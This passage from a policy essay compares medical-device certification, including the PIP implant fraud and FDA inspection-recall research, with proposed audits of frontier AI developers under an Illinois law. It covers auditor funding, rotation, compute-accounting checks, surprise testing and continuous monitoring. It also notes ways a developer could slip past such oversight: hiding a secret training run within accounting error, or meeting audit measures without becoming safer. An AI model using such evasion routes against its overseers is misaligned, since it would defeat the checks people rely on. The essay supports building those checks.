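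TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the German certifiers' association, objects that this would largely abolish unannounced audits. The association's members sell audits, so they have an interest in keeping them. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers and has the opposite interest, says that certifiers could concentrate on companies with a poor record or warning signs after sale. PIP is a difficult case for that argument. By TÜV's own account, reported ruptures of PIP's implants stayed close to the average for other makers until late 2009, seven years into the fraud, so the reports would have given certifiers little reason to visit before then.

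### Whether inspections predict quality

Most companies are not committing fraud, and for them an ordinary inspection can reveal a lot. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) tested whether the results of FDA inspections predicted later recalls. It used seven years of data covering 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants (DOTmed, 2017). Its statistical model estimated how a plant's recall rate varied with the result of its last inspection and with how often the same investigator had inspected it before.

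Inspection results predicted recalls when the investigator was new to the plant but became unreliable on repeat visits. Whatever the investigator had concluded, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after their second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. A plant with a 10% chance of a recall after the first visit, for example, would have a chance of about 12% after the second and 16% after the third. Siemsen suggests that a plant may relax its standards as its managers get to know the investigator (quoted in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*). George Ball also sees a risk of complacency among investigators, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017).

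The researchers estimated that rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%. That is probably optimistic, because it assumes that familiarity causes all of the extra recalls. FDA inspects risky or troubled plants more often, so the plants visited three times by the same investigator may have been worse to begin with. A good inspector might also cause some recalls by uncovering faults. The 57% figure rests on only 171 third visits, compared with 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, according to the online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* The finding about first visits is more secure, and it is the best evidence that a regulator can learn something about a company's products by examining the company.

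### Who pays and who chooses

PIP appointed and paid its own certifier. Under the Illinois law, large AI developers will likewise hire the auditors who judge them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from July 2026, raises the same concern about an industry-funded standards body for AI. Like Lorica, it cites the credit rating agencies. It recommends that AI companies not fund the writing of safety specifications, though they could pay for shared testing tools.

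Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that developers could not shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Levi and colleagues explain that Illinois can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the law. If lawmakers extended those fees to audits, the state could choose and pay the auditors. Developers would still fund the audits but could not fire an auditor for being strict.

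Auditors would need to be rotated even without a financial conflict. The investigators in the recall study worked for the government, and the plants neither chose nor paid them, but their judgments still became less reliable as they grew familiar with a plant. Rotation will be difficult while there are so few qualified AI auditors, and a newcomer may need months to understand how a developer trains and tests its models. An audit firm could instead replace the person in charge every year or two and keep some of the team.

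Someone also has to check the auditors. Five countries (Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States) do this for devices through the Medical Device Single Audit Program. A private organization carries out one audit against ISO 13485 and each country's additional rules, with a full audit every three years and smaller ones in between. The regulators decide which organizations can take part and assess those organizations' work, including by watching some audits. Manufacturers still pay their auditors, but a lax auditor risks losing its place in the program. FDA still inspects these manufacturers for cause and reviews their products, so even this well-supervised audit doesn't replace product review.

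Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could revoke auditors' accreditation.

### Access and surprise

Outside evaluators currently see unreleased models at the developer's discretion, under a nondisclosure agreement and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A developer that can withdraw access has leverage over the evaluator even if it does not pay for the evaluation. A certificate would need to guarantee evaluators access for as long as the certificate was valid.

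Records of computing power could serve the same purpose as records of PIP's gel purchases. An auditor could add up the chip-hours a developer paid for, subtract those it used for declared training runs, experiments and customers, and ask about the rest. The auditor would not need to understand what the model has learned. This check would have exposed a discrepancy the size of PIP's, but a secret training run could fit within an ordinary accounting error. Suppose Cedar, the invented developer with a powerful unreleased model, buys 700 million chip-hours a year. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1% of those chip-hours provides about 10^25 operations, twice what its rival Birch used to train a model nearly as good as the best in the world.

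Unannounced checks would be cheaper for AI than for device factories. An auditor could open an ordinary customer account and repeat some of the safety tests without telling the developer, to confirm that the public service uses the same model and filters as the version that passed. The auditor could also demand the logs for a random day. Checking data centers and internal models would still require visits. If those visits happened only for cause, as Europe proposes for devices, the auditor would first have to find a cause in records the developer controls.

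### When the model changes

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that "point-in-time certification fails for systems that change between measurements." That is true of any certificate that simply lasts until a fixed date. Osborne Clarke reports that if Europe drops its five-year limit on device certificates, most will have no expiry date, only periodic reviews. That may be tolerable for implants, which change slowly, but a frontier developer might replace its best model several times before the first review.

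Brundage and colleagues accept the problem and answer it with continuous monitoring. Each audit finding would state the assumptions it depends on, and would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would watch for changes in the running service. A certificate built this way would expire in parts:

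| Finding | What would end it | How the auditor would find out |
|---|---|---|
| The company follows its release rules | A release that broke them, or a year without a new audit | Release records and interviews |
| The model stays within its authorized access | A new model or tool, or a weaker filter | Automated comparison with the version tested |
| Declared projects account for the computing power | A gap in the records, or a new data center | Invoices and usage logs |
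| The weights are secure | A theft, or a move to new servers | Incident reports and surprise visits |

The Pre-Cert pilot offers some support for this approach. FDA found that tracking a company's performance measures over time was more informative than reading its procedures. But the agency had trouble turning data from only nine companies into a consistent method. AI developers would need to agree on measures that auditors could compare. They could also learn to satisfy those measures without becoming safer, so auditors should be free to change them.

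The Illinois law falls well short of continuous monitoring. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model between its annual audits, it only has to publish its own risk report. Lawmakers could require an outside review of each new generation of models, and let the existing findings stand for small updates that stay within a change control plan agreed in advance.

Monitoring can show that a model has changed, but not whether the new one is safe. If Cedar trained a successor to its unreleased model, the findings about the company's release rules and security might still apply, in which case reviewers would not have to repeat that work. The findings about the old model's behavior would no longer apply, and someone would have to test the new model before Cedar's staff relied on it.
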